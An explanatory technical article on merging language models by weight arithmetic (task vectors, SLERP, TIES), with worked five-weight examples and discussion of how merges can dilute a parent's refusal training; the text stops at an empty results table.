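# Merging language models with SLERP, TIES and DARE, and what happens to their safety training

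## What a merge combines and when it can work

Model merging builds one language model from two or more existing ones by arithmetic on their weights, with no further training. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine which text it produces for a given input. They are arranged in matrices, and the model's architecture, the fixed plan of its layers, sets their number and shapes. Two models with the same architecture therefore have the same number of weights in the same places, so a program can combine each weight in one model with the matching weight in the other and save the results as a new model. Running the new model takes no more computation than running either original, whereas running both and pooling their answers would take twice as much.

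The models that go into a merge nearly always come from fine-tuning. A developer first pretrains a model on a huge body of general text. Fine-tuning then continues the training from the resulting weights on a much smaller set of examples, such as medical questions or computer code. The base model is the model that fine-tuning starts from, a parent is any fine-tuned model that goes into a merge, and the merged model is the result. Many fine-tuned models are shared as compact LoRA adapters, which store the change to a weight matrix as two small matrices and leave the base model's weights untouched. When the model runs, it adds the product of the two small matrices to the large one. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) writes this update as sBA, where B and A are the small matrices and s is a scaling number.

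Refusal training is also a form of fine-tuning. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for declining such requests. Here, "aligned" means only that a model has had this training. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines, and the attack success rate is the share that get a harmful, compliant answer. The two need not add up to 100%, because garbled or off-topic replies count towards neither, so a merge that breaks the model can lower both. Refusal training changes the same weights as other fine-tuning, and merging methods can't distinguish its changes from the rest.

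How common merges are depends on where one counts. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) puts them at roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. Anyone can make a merge on a home computer and enter it, so the leaderboard probably has a higher share of merges than the repository as a whole. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, which records merging as one of four ways a model can derive from others, alongside fine-tuning, adapters and quantization (rounding the weights to save memory). *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) traces 21% of downloads to supervised fine-tunes, 16% to models with continued pretraining and 4% to quantized copies. Merges are not among these three leading kinds.

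### Task vectors, averaging and task arithmetic

Write θ for the complete list of a model's weights. Subtracting the base model from a parent, weight by weight, gives

τ = θ_parent − θ_base

which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named the task vector. Each entry (some papers call the entries delta parameters) records how far fine-tuning moved one weight, and in which direction. Adding the whole task vector back to the base model returns the parent.

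Plain averaging makes no use of the base model. It takes the mean of the parents' weights:

θ = (θ_1 + θ_2 + … + θ_n) / n

Task arithmetic starts from the base model and adds the task vectors to it, each multiplied by a merge weight λ:

θ = θ_base + Σ λ_i τ_i

In most of their experiments, Ilharco and colleagues used one λ for the whole sum and chose it by testing values on held-out data. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) and other sources use a separate λ_i for each parent.

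The two recipes are closer than they look. Every parent equals the base model plus its own task vector, so the average of the parents equals the base model plus the average of the task vectors. Plain averaging is therefore task arithmetic with every λ_i set to 1/n. In the other direction, substituting θ_i − θ_base for τ_i turns the formula for task arithmetic into

θ = (1 − Σ λ_i) θ_base + Σ λ_i θ_i

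This is a weighted average in which the base model's weight is 1 minus the sum of the parents' merge weights, so it is negative when that sum exceeds 1. For example, two parents with a merge weight of 1 each give θ_A + θ_B − θ_base, a point outside the triangle that the three models form.

A model with five weights is enough to show what goes wrong. In this example, every weight of the base model is 1, and the weights of two parents, A and B, have changed from 1 as follows.

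| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Task vector A | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.20 |
| Task vector B | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average of the task vectors | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.25 | −0.005 | 0.025 |
| Merged model (plain average) | 1.15 | 1.125 | 1.25 | 0.995 | 1.025 |

Fine-tuning moved the third weight in the same direction in both parents, and the merged model keeps a change of 0.25, which is between theirs. Fine-tuning lowered the fifth weight by 0.20 in parent A but raised it by 0.25 in parent B, both large changes, and the merged model is left with (−0.20 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.025. That is a tenth of B's change and in the opposite direction from A's. If both tasks depended on the fifth weight, averaging nearly erases what each parent learned there. The changes to the fourth weight also nearly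 cancel, but little is lost because they were small in both parents.

Raising the merge weight equally for both parents does not fix this. With λ = 1 for both, the changes are 0.50 on the third weight and 0.05 on the fifth, still a ratio of ten to one. In parent A, however, the fifth change was two thirds the size of the third, and in parent B it was larger. Unequal merge weights do alter the ratio, but they favour one parent everywhere. A weight that one parent raised and another lowered has a sign conflict, and four of the five weights here have one. *TIES-MERGING* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) found such conflicts in real merges of only two models, and more of them as the number of models grew.

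The choice of base model also determines whether the refusal training is in the base weights or in a task vector. Meta's Llama-2-7B is a pretrained model, and Llama-2-7B-chat is the aligned model that Meta made from it. In a merge that uses Llama-2-7B as its base, the refusal training is part of the chat model's task vector, and a merge weight of 0.5 halves every weight change it made. The refusal rate need not halve, because behaviour does not change in proportion to the weights. If the base is instead an already aligned model and both parents are fine-tuned from it, the refusal training is in θ_base at full weight, and the merge affects it only through the changes made by the parents' own fine-tuning.

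### Why averaging weights can work at all

Averaging the weights of two good models can produce a bad one. A network's output depends on its weights through many layers of multiplication and non-linear steps, and the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is generally high almost everywhere between two low points. To test a pair of models with weights θ_1 and θ_2, researchers measure the loss of the mixture (1 − t)θ_1 + tθ_2 at steps from t = 0 to t = 1, which follows a straight line from one model to the other. A rise and fall in loss along this line is called a barrier. Without a barrier, the two models are linearly connected, and their average should work about as well as they do.

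In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of image classifiers from identical random weights, varying only the order of the training images and the random distortions applied to them. They then measured the error of 30 evenly spaced mixtures of the two copies' weights. For every network except LeNet, a very small digit-reading network, error between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing, although both copies worked well. In a second round, the copies shared the first part of their training before separating. This rise in error shrank as the shared part grew, and disappeared when the copies shared the first 3% of training for ResNet-20, a small image network, and the first 20% for the much larger ResNet-50. The shorter separate training could have explained this, but the results were the same when the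 team let copies of two of the networks train for the full length after the split.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, asked the same question about fine-tuned models. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it twice on the same new task, such as recognising clip art or reading chest X-rays. They found no barrier on the line between the two fine-tuned models. Pairs trained on the new task from random weights had clear barriers, even when both models started from the same random weights. So a shared starting point is not enough; the models need some shared training, and pretraining provides a lot of it. The fine-tuned pairs were also closer together in their weights. On clip art, the distance was 178 for the fine-tuned pair and 822 for the pair trained from scratch, though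 on chest X-rays the difference was much smaller, 200 against 255.

Separate training does such damage partly because the internal units of a network have no fixed order. Swapping two units within a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, note that a network with L hidden layers of n units each can be written in (n!)^L equivalent ways. Two separately trained networks will have their units in different orders, so averaging them blends unrelated units. Fine-tuning starts after pretraining has given each unit its role, and mostly leaves those roles unchanged. Song and Zheng call the shared pretrained start the most important single factor in whether models can be merged.

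They also show that the loss at the midpoint exceeds the parents' average loss by at most (L/8)‖θ_1 − θ_2‖², where L here is a limit on how sharply the loss surface can curve. For the same L, the distances that Neyshabur and colleagues measured on clip art make this bound about 21 times higher for the pair trained from scratch. Because it is only an upper bound, it guarantees a small excess loss when the parents lie close together but doesn't establish whether the excess is large when they lie far apart.

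*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) showed that an average of several models could be better than any one of them. The team fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, 72 times on ImageNet with different training settings. The best single model reached 80.38% accuracy, and the average of all 72 reached 79.97%. A greedy average reached 81.03%. It starts with the best model and tries the others in order of accuracy, keeping each one only if accuracy on held-out images does not fall. Across five separately collected sets of test images, one of them made up of sketches, both averages beat the best single model by about three points. The plain average's lower score on ImageNet shows that merging models of mixed quality can reduce accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that this can happen because fine-tuning with a high learning rate (large steps at each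 update) can carry a model out of the low-loss region that the others share.

The 72 models had all learned the same task. Ilharco and colleagues added up task vectors from different tasks, a step that most merges of language models now rely on. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight kinds of image, including traffic signs, satellite photographs and house numbers, and compared each merged model with the specialist for each task. With λ tuned on held-out data, pairs of task vectors kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best model built from all eight kept 91.2%. The gains on text were slight. The team searched 427 public fine-tunes of the language model T5 for task vectors that would help on four classification tasks, and the best ones raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6.

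There are several explanations for why changes for different tasks can be added together without much interference. Ilharco and colleagues observed that task vectors from different tasks are nearly at right angles to one another, and they guessed that this limits the interference. Interference is still possible, since task vectors A and B in the example above are not far from a right angle (the cosine of the angle is about −0.19) but cancel on the fifth weight. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) argue in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* that the crucial property is weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes what the model does on inputs from its own task but not on inputs from the other tasks.

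Crisostomi shows how adding task vectors can approximate training on both tasks together. If each parent takes a single training step from the base model, over its whole dataset, then τ_i = −η∇L_i, where η is the learning rate and ∇L_i is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on task i rises fastest. The sum of the task vectors is −η∇(L_1 + L_2), which is exactly the step that training on both tasks together would have taken. With longer fine-tuning the match is only approximate, and the error grows with η² and with the curvature of the loss. This fits Ilharco and colleagues' other finding that higher learning rates hurt merged models sooner than they hurt the parents.

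Nearly all of the early evidence comes from image classifiers. Evidence for chat models comes from later work, such as *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024), which describes merging Llama-2-7B-chat with Meditron-7B, a version of Llama-2-7B trained further on a large medical corpus. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the chat model scored 35.90, Meditron 38.40 and a linear interpolation of the two 39.10. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they scored 46.37, 33.06 and 48.44. So a shared base was enough for this merge to work, even after long further training. The choice of method also mattered. A merge that combined DARE and TIES scored 36.37 on the licensing exam, below Meditron, although the paper's text reports that every merge beat Meditron on the medical tests. The results table covers six tests of knowledge and reasoning but not refusals, even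 though one parent was an aligned model.

### MergeKit and the checks before a merge

Goddard and colleagues made those merges with MergeKit, an open-source program. Arcee AI, the company they worked for, maintains it, and by 2024 people had used it to merge thousands of models. It is still under development, with Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* listing a code change on 22 October 2026. The user writes a short text file that names the merge method, the models, the merge weights and the number format, and can vary the settings from layer to layer. According to Arcee AI's *mergekit* documentation, the program runs on an ordinary processor, or faster with as little as 8 GB of graphics memory, because it loads only the matrices it currently needs. It offers plain averaging, SLERP, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and about ten other methods. Users must name the base model for task arithmetic, TIES and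 DARE, but naming one has no effect on plain averaging.

The arithmetic runs on any parent models whose matrices have the same shapes, even if the models have nothing else in common, so the user has to check that the merge makes sense.

Every method here works weight by weight, so the parent models must have the same number of layers and the same size for every matrix. Two models with seven billion weights each can still differ in either respect. Compatibility is easy to check because each model's configuration file lists the dimensions.

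Checking for a common base takes more care, because two models of identical shape may come from different bases. Pages on Hugging Face can carry a tag that links a fine-tune to the model it came from, but documentation is often missing. Laufer and colleagues found a model card, the page that describes a model, for only 67% of the models they studied. The link should also lead to the exact checkpoint, because a fine-tune of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has a different base from a fine-tune of Llama-3.2-3B. Where the records are missing, subtracting the supposed base's weights from the parent's gives a clue. In the experiments of Neyshabur and colleagues, the fine-tuned models lay at a distance of 157 to 237 from their pretrained model, and networks trained from scratch at 598 to 812. A parent that is very far from its supposed base probably had a different one.

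A tokenizer cuts text into numbered pieces, called tokens, before the model processes it, and the model has a row of weights for each token. If token 5,000 is one word in parent A and an unrelated one in parent B, a merge blends two unrelated rows. MergeKit can match the rows by token and, by default, gives the merged model every token that any parent has. If a model lacks a token, MergeKit fills in the base model's row, or the row of the only model that has the token, or otherwise an average of the available rows. This aligns the rows, but the later layers of a parent that was trained without a token have still learned nothing about it. Even parents with identical vocabularies can differ in smaller settings. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) combined pretrained and aligned versions of Llama 2 and of Qwen 2.5 by stacking layers from each. The vocabularies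 matched, but the merged models still needed their own settings for the maximum text length and for the tokens that mark the end of a text.

A chat template is a fixed set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply should begin. A chat model learns its behaviour, including refusals, with one template, and parent models from different developers often use different ones. MergeKit's automatic setting picks the template that most of the input models share. If there are only two parents and their templates differ, there is no majority, so the person merging them should choose one explicitly and test the merged model with it.

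The remaining check is to run each parent alone, in its own template, on the tasks it is supposed to bring to the merge and on a set of harmful requests. Public fine-tunes vary a great deal. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) collected twelve for each base model, and the twelve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct include one tuned for safety by its developers and another altered by its uploader to stop refusing. The training settings are often unknown too, and Ilharco and colleagues suspected that high learning rates caused some of their uneven results with other people's text models. Without scores for each parent, nobody can tell whether a low refusal rate came from the merge or was already present in one of the parents.

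## Interpolating between two models with SLERP

Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, merges two models by moving from one parent's weights to the other's along an arc, whereas averaging moves along a straight line. Both methods multiply each parent's weights by a number and add the results, differing only in the formula for those two numbers.

SLERP comes from computer animation, and NVIDIA traces it to Ken Shoemake's 1985 paper *Animating Rotation with Quaternion Curves*. A quaternion is a list of four numbers, and it describes a rotation when its length (the square root of the sum of the squared numbers) is 1. An animator sets an object's orientation at two moments, and a program fills in the frames between them. SLERP does this by moving at a steady pace along the arc between the two quaternions, where every point has length 1, so the object turns at a constant speed. Points on the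 straight line between the quaternions are shorter than 1, so they don't describe rotations.

White's *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) recommended the arc for models that turn a list of random numbers into an image. Researchers often blended two such lists to see the images in between. White's example is a list of 100 numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Nearly all such lists have a length between 8 and 12, but the average of two has a length of about 7, which almost never occurs in training. Following the arc avoided the weak images that came from the middle of the straight line. However, *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) mentions poor results with SLERP in such models when the lists came from real photographs instead of random draws.

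Papers on language models credit different sources for SLERP. Goddard and colleagues credit Shoemake and link to LLM-SLERP-Merge, a script by the GitHub user Digitous, while *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) credits White. But neither of the original reasons for using an arc applies directly to a trained model's weights, because they are not rotations or random draws from a known bell curve.

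### The formula and its settings

SLERP treats a weight matrix as one long list of numbers. If a and b are the matching matrices from parents A and B, the merged matrix is

slerp(a, b; t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] a + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] b

cos Ω = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, ‖a‖ is the length of a, and Ω is the angle between the two lists. *Querit-Reranker* (2026) uses this form to merge versions of a model that ranks search results. Every matrix has its own Ω, so the two multipliers can differ between matrices even when t is the same for all of them.

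The interpolation fraction t sets how far the merge lies from parent A towards parent B. SLERP returns A at t = 0, B at t = 1 and the midpoint of the arc at t = 0.5, which is the default in *Merge Large Language Models using SLERP*, a tutorial for the merging program FusionBench. The name `base_model` in MergeKit's file format can be misleading, because it refers to the model that SLERP returns at t = 0. That model is one of the two parents, and SLERP does not use the base model from which they were fine-tuned. A user who enters the real base model there, with a fine-tune as the other model, gets a weakened version of that fine-tune.

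MergeKit also accepts different values of t for different parts of the model. According to Arcee AI, a user can give a list of values, which the program interpolates across the layers, and can use filters to treat attention blocks and feed-forward blocks separately. Attention blocks carry information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks process each token on its own. In a 32-layer model, for example, a user could set t to [0, 0.5, 1] for attention, [1, 0.5, 0] for feed-forward blocks and 0.5 for everything else. The attention block would then come entirely from parent A in the first layer and entirely from parent B in the last, with t at about 0.26 in the ninth. The feed-forward blocks would shift from B to A instead. A block with t = 0 contains nothing from parent B, so if B is the only aligned parent, that block gets none of its refusal training.

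### What the arc preserves

The usual argument for SLERP is that averaging shrinks the weights. When two weight vectors of equal length point in different directions, their average has only cos(Ω/2) times that length, where Ω is the angle between them. At 90 degrees, the average keeps 71% of the length. SLERP keeps the full length at the midpoint by multiplying each vector by 0.707 instead of 0.5.

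| Angle between the parents | Cosine | SLERP multiplier at t = 0.5 | Length kept by a straight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0.707 | 70.7% |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.577 | 86.6% |
| 17.5° | 0.954 | 0.506 | 98.8% |
| 1.8° | 0.9995 | 0.50006 | 99.9875% |

SLERP keeps the length constant only if both parents have the same length, as *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023) states. Suppose a has length 1, b has length 3, and they are at right angles. The SLERP midpoint then has length 2.24, and the straight average has length 1.58. Some programs deal with this by separating direction from length. The version in *RAIN-Merging* (2026) scales both matrices to length 1, interpolates between them, and multiplies the result by the original length. If the parents' lengths differ, such a program needs a rule for choosing which length to use.

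The reason for preserving length is also unclear. *DeLERP* (2025), a community article on Hugging Face, points out that length is the distance from a model whose weights are all zero, and that there is no particular reason to preserve this distance. For fine-tuned models, the base model is a more natural reference point, since fine-tuning started there. A merged model can have the same length as its parents and still have lost much of what they learned.

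SLERP's other supposed benefit is that it accounts for the angle between the parents. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* describes this as a way to keep more of an aligned model's features. At t = 0.5, however, the formula multiplies both parents by the same number, so each merged matrix is the plain average multiplied by a constant slightly above 1 and points in the same direction. *SimMerge* (2026), which compares linear and spherical merges, also uses t = 0.5 unless it states otherwise. Its version of SLERP first scales the matrices to equal length, so its result can point in a different direction from the plain average, but only to the extent that the parents' lengths differ.

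### Why it makes little difference to whole models

Parents with the same base model are nearly parallel, because most of each weight comes from pretraining, which they share. Suppose each parent's task vector is 2% as long as the base model's matrix, and the two task vectors are at right angles to each other and to that matrix. The cosine between the parents is then about 0.9996. If the task vectors were 10% as long as the matrix, the cosine would be 0.990, and a straight average would be only 0.25% shorter than the parents. Fine-tuning would have to overwrite most of what pretraining left in the weights to bring the parents to 90 degrees, the case that makes SLERP look necessary.

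The formula breaks down for parallel lists, because sin Ω is then zero and the multipliers become 0/0. Programs therefore switch to a straight line when the angle is very small. FusionBench switches when the cosine, ignoring its sign, exceeds 0.9995, and Coinfeeds reproduces a widely copied function with the same default. Two equally long parents with a cosine of 0.9995 differ by about 3% of their length. The midpoints of the two paths then differ in length by only about 0.0125%, so the switch makes no practical difference. The cut-off is a choice about numerical precision, and *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) uses a much smaller angle, 0.0001 radians (about 0.006 degrees). With the 0.9995 rule, a merge labelled SLERP can be a plain weighted average in many, possibly all, of its matrices.

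At the opposite extreme, when the cosine is near −1, a straight average almost cancels to zero. *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization* (2024) gives this risk as its reason for using SLERP. Parents that share a pretrained model have a cosine far from −1.

The five-weight example from the previous section has much larger changes than a typical fine-tune, with task vectors about a quarter and a fifth as long as the base model's weights. Adding them to the base gives parent A the weights (1.40, 0.95, 1.30, 1.02, 0.80) and parent B the weights (0.90, 1.30, 1.20, 0.97, 1.25). The sum of the products of matching entries is 6.044, and the lengths are 2.497 and 2.538, so

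cos Ω = 6.044 / (2.497 × 2.538) ≈ 0.954

The angle is about 17.5 degrees. At t = 0.5 each parent gets a multiplier of 0.506, compared with 0.500 for a plain average.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.150 | 1.125 | 1.250 | 0.995 | 1.025 |
| SLERP on whole weights | 1.164 | 1.138 | 1.265 | 1.007 | 1.037 |
| SLERP on task vectors | 1.235 | 1.196 | 1.392 | 0.992 | 1.039 |

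At t = 0.5, SLERP on whole weights only made every number 1.2% larger than linear interpolation would, so the sign conflict on the fifth weight remains. The difference is also small at other values of t. At t = 0.25, for example, SLERP's multipliers are 0.755 and 0.254, compared with 0.750 and 0.250 for linear interpolation.

### SLERP on task vectors

Subtracting the base model first matters because it removes the part that the parents share. Ilharco and colleagues found that, in image models, task vectors from different tasks are often nearly at right angles. High dimension makes this likely. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* gives 1/√d as the typical size of the cosine between random lists of d numbers, or about 0.0002 for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. But task vectors are not random, and two fine-tunes for similar tasks can have much in common.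 *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that task vectors are nearly at right angles, but only for models trained with an extra penalty that pushes the weight changes into a special form, so the proof doesn't cover ordinary fine-tunes.

MergeKit offers SLERP on task vectors through NuSLERP, a variant in which naming a base model is optional. For task vectors of equal length at right angles, the midpoint is

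θ = θ_base + 0.707 τ_A + 0.707 τ_B

This is task arithmetic with both merge weights set to 0.707. A plain average sets them to 0.5, so the changes here are 41% larger. In the five-weight example, the cosine between the task vectors is −0.19, which raises both merge weights to 0.784 and makes the changes 57% larger than in the average. The change to the fifth weight is still only a tenth of the change to the third.

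SLERP on task vectors computes a merge weight from the angle between them, and a user could enter the same weight directly. When it beats plain averaging, the gain may come only from the larger merge weight, so a fair comparison would use task arithmetic with the same weights. The same weight also applies to an aligned parent's refusal training. With Llama-2-7B as the base model and an angle of 90 degrees, SLERP on task vectors keeps about 71% of each change made by the chat training, while plain averaging keeps half.

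### The evidence for a better path

Goddard and colleagues go further, inferring from SLERP's success that there is often a spherical path with a lower loss barrier than the straight one. But there may be no barrier between two fine-tunes of the same model, as Neyshabur and colleagues found for image classifiers. And when the parents are nearly parallel, the two paths pass through almost the same weights. The arc could then have a much lower barrier only if enlarging every matrix by a fraction of a percent sharply reduced the loss.

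In Goddard and colleagues' own merges of Llama-2-7B-chat with Meditron-7B, SLERP and linear interpolation scored almost the same. On the US medical licensing exam, SLERP scored 39.20 and linear interpolation 39.10. Across the six tests, SLERP led on four by 0.01 to 0.26 points, tied on one, and trailed by 0.47 on MMLU. They concluded that SLERP appeared to do best in the medical domain, but its leads there were small even though Meditron had been through long further training, which should have widened the angle between the two models more than ordinary fine-tuning does. SLERP also matched plain averaging in merges of Google's Gemma models.

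Other comparisons don't show a clear advantage for SLERP either. *Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization* (2025) merged a model trained to answer questions about images with its underlying language model, using both linear interpolation and SLERP at three ratios. No setting gave the best overall trade-off, and the paper's recommendations were about the ratio: 75% of the image-trained model to preserve other languages, and 25% for general work with images.

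In *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*, kosti examined an often-cited set of 110 community merges made by a program that picks two models at random from the top 20 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The program used SLERP for 61 merges and DARE combined with TIES for the other 49. SLERP had slightly more of the high scores, but not consistently, and kosti called the comparison not very informative. The set contains no linear merges, so it can't show how SLERP compares with linear merging.

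SLERP's reputation also comes partly from work in materials science. In *Fine-tuning large language models for domain adaptation* (2024), Lu, Luu and Buehler trained models on materials science with methods including continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences between answers, then merged the results with SLERP. Merged versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did better on questions from the field than either parent, which they described as the emergence of new capabilities. A model with 1.7 billion weights did not necessarily show the same gain, so they suggested that size may be important.

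Those results are a reason to try merging, but they don't show that SLERP's arc made the merged models better than their parents, because the straight-line merge of Llama-2-7B-chat and Meditron-7B also beat both of its parents on all six tests. The effect of model size is also a hypothesis, since the comparison included only one very small model.

### More than two models

SLERP interpolates along an arc between two points, so it accepts exactly two models. To merge three, a user can merge A with B and then merge the result with C, but the order can matter. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports an example from the development of a company's in-house model, where the developers merged two experts trained on tasks with checkable answers and one general expert. Merging the two specialised experts first and then adding the general one worked better than the other orders, and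 the difference was larger than the variation between checkpoints of the experts.

The order of merging can matter even with linear interpolation. If three models are merged in two steps with t = 0.5, the last one added makes up half of the merge and the other two a quarter each. *Querit-Reranker* corrects for this by setting t at each step to the new model's weight divided by the total weight so far, including the new model. For three equally weighted models, t is 1/2 in the first step and 1/3 in the second. With linear interpolation, each model then contributes a third, whatever the order. With SLERP, the order still has some effect, but it is small if the models are nearly parallel.

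MergeKit has two methods that merge all the models at once. Multi-SLERP extends SLERP to any number of models, with weights that sum to 1 (*Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings*, 2026). It starts from the weighted mean, averages the directions and distances to each model along the sphere, and moves to the resulting point. anjohn0077's model card *NEXS Multi-SLERP Merges* describes four merges that apply the method to task vectors, each limited to models with the same architecture and base. The Karcher mean method looks for the point on the sphere with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the models. If the inputs are whole models fine-tuned from one base, both methods give nearly the same result as a weighted average, which also accepts any number of models and doesn't depend on their order.

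## Trimming changes and settling sign conflicts with TIES

Averaging and SLERP apply one rule to every weight, whether or not the parents changed it in the same direction. TIES, which Yadav and colleagues introduced in *TIES-MERGING*, first checks which changes are large and whether they have the same sign. Its name comes from its steps: trim, elect sign and merge. It works on task vectors and accepts any number of parents.

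Yadav and colleagues traced much of the loss in earlier merges to two kinds of interference. The first is dilution by redundant changes. Fine-tuning moves many weights slightly, and most of these small changes do nothing for the task, but averaging still includes them. If a weight rose by 0.40 in parent A and by 0.02 in parent B, the average is 0.21, so the merge loses nearly half of A's change because of what was probably noise in B. The second is sign conflict, where large changes in opposite directions cancel. In the five-weight example, the changes to the fifth weight were −0.20 and 0.25, which averaged to 0.025.

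Two experiments supported this diagnosis. In the first, the team took models fine-tuned for eleven language tasks and reset all but the largest 20% of each task vector's entries to zero. The average score did not fall. In the second, reversing the signs of the largest 20% of entries ruined the models, while reversing the signs of the small ones had little effect. Both experiments tested single models, so they show that a parent can do without most of its small changes, but not that removing them improves a merge.

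### The algorithm

Write τ_ij for entry j of parent i's task vector. Trimming keeps the k% of entries in each task vector with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Call the trimmed entries τ̂_ij. Each position then gets an elected sign, which is the sign of the sum of the trimmed entries there:

γ_j = sign(Σ_i τ̂_ij)

If the positive entries at a position add up to more than the negative ones, the position elects plus. The merged change m_j is the average of the entries that agree with the elected sign:

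m_j = (1/|A_j|) Σ_{i in A_j} τ̂_ij

Here A_j is the set of parents whose trimmed entry at position j has the sign γ_j, and |A_j| is the number of parents in it. Entries with the losing sign drop out. So do the zeros left by trimming, which means that a change surviving in only one parent keeps its full size however many parents there are. Where nothing survives, m_j is zero. The last step multiplies the result by a merge weight and adds it to the base model:

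θ = θ_base + λm

Programs usually express k as a fraction called the density. Hugging Face's *Model merge*, the documentation for the merging functions in its PEFT library, defines density as the fraction of values to preserve, so a density of 0.2 discards 80% of them.

### The five-weight example

With k = 60%, each parent keeps three of its five changes. Parent A keeps entries 1, 3 and 5, and parent B keeps entries 2, 3 and 5.

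| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector A, trimmed | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Task vector B, trimmed | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Elected sign | + | + | + | none | + |
| Merged change, TIES | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Merged change, plain average | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.25 | −0.005 | 0.025 |
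| Merged model, TIES with λ = 1 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

For each of the first two weights, TIES keeps all of the larger change, whereas averaging kept less than half of it. The third weight comes out the same under both methods because both parents raised it substantially. TIES resets the fourth to its value in the base model.

For the fifth weight, TIES keeps B's full change of 0.25 and discards A's change of −0.20, although the two are close in size. The weight is 0.80 in parent A and 1.25 in the merged model, a difference of 0.45. Plain averaging would have left it 0.225 away from A's value, and the base model's value is only 0.20 away. If A's task depends on this weight, TIES does more harm there than averaging or keeping the base model's value.

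Trimming has almost no effect in this example. Without it (k = 100%), the merged change is (0.40, 0.30, 0.25, −0.03, 0.25), which differs from the trimmed result only on the fourth weight. When two parents conflict, the sign election drops the smaller entry whether or not it would have been trimmed. Trimming matters where a small entry has the same sign as a large one, as with 0.40 and 0.02 above, because the small entry would otherwise pull the average down.

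### Versions that give different results

Programs and papers trim in different ways, which can change the merged model. Yadav and colleagues rank all the entries of a task vector together, so a matrix that fine-tuning changed heavily keeps more entries than one it barely changed. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* describes trimming within each layer, so every layer keeps the same share of its entries.

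*Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* multiplies each parent's trimmed task vector by its merge weight before the sign election, so the weights can decide which sign is elected. Suppose A has a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4. The sum at the fifth position is then 0.6 × (−0.20) + 0.4 × 0.25 = −0.02, so TIES elects the minus sign, keeps A's change and drops B's. A weighted average at this position would have moved only from 0.025 with equal weights to −0.02. Under TIES, a small adjustment to the weights can replace one parent's large change with the other's, which happens here once A's weight exceeds 1.25 times B's.

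The sign election can also count parents instead of adding up the sizes of their changes. *Task-Aware LoRA Adapter Composition via Similarity Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) does this with PEFT's "frequency" setting and a density of about 0.5. If three parents have changes of 0.50, −0.10 and −0.10, the original rule picks plus, while a count picks minus. Counting can't settle a conflict between only two parents, because the result is always a one-to-one tie.

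The formula in the in-the-wild study also uses a different divisor. It divides the sum of the agreeing entries by the number of all parents, not just those that agree. In the example, this gives (0.20, 0.15, 0.25, 0, 0.125), which still settles the conflict on the fifth weight but halves every change that only one parent contributes. With twelve parents, such a change would shrink to a twelfth. Because the two formulas scale changes differently, copying a λ setting from one program to another can make a merge much stronger or weaker.

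### The original experiments

Yadav and colleagues compared TIES with other methods on models that were small even by 2023 standards. They fine-tuned two sizes of the language model T5 on seven tasks, including question answering and recognising paraphrases, and merged the seven resulting models at each size. For images, they used versions of CLIP, including ViT-L/14, and the eight tasks from Ilharco and colleagues' work. The scores below are averages over the tasks, with settings tuned on held-out data. Joint training means fine-tuning one model on all the tasks at once.

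| Model | Task arithmetic | TIES | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
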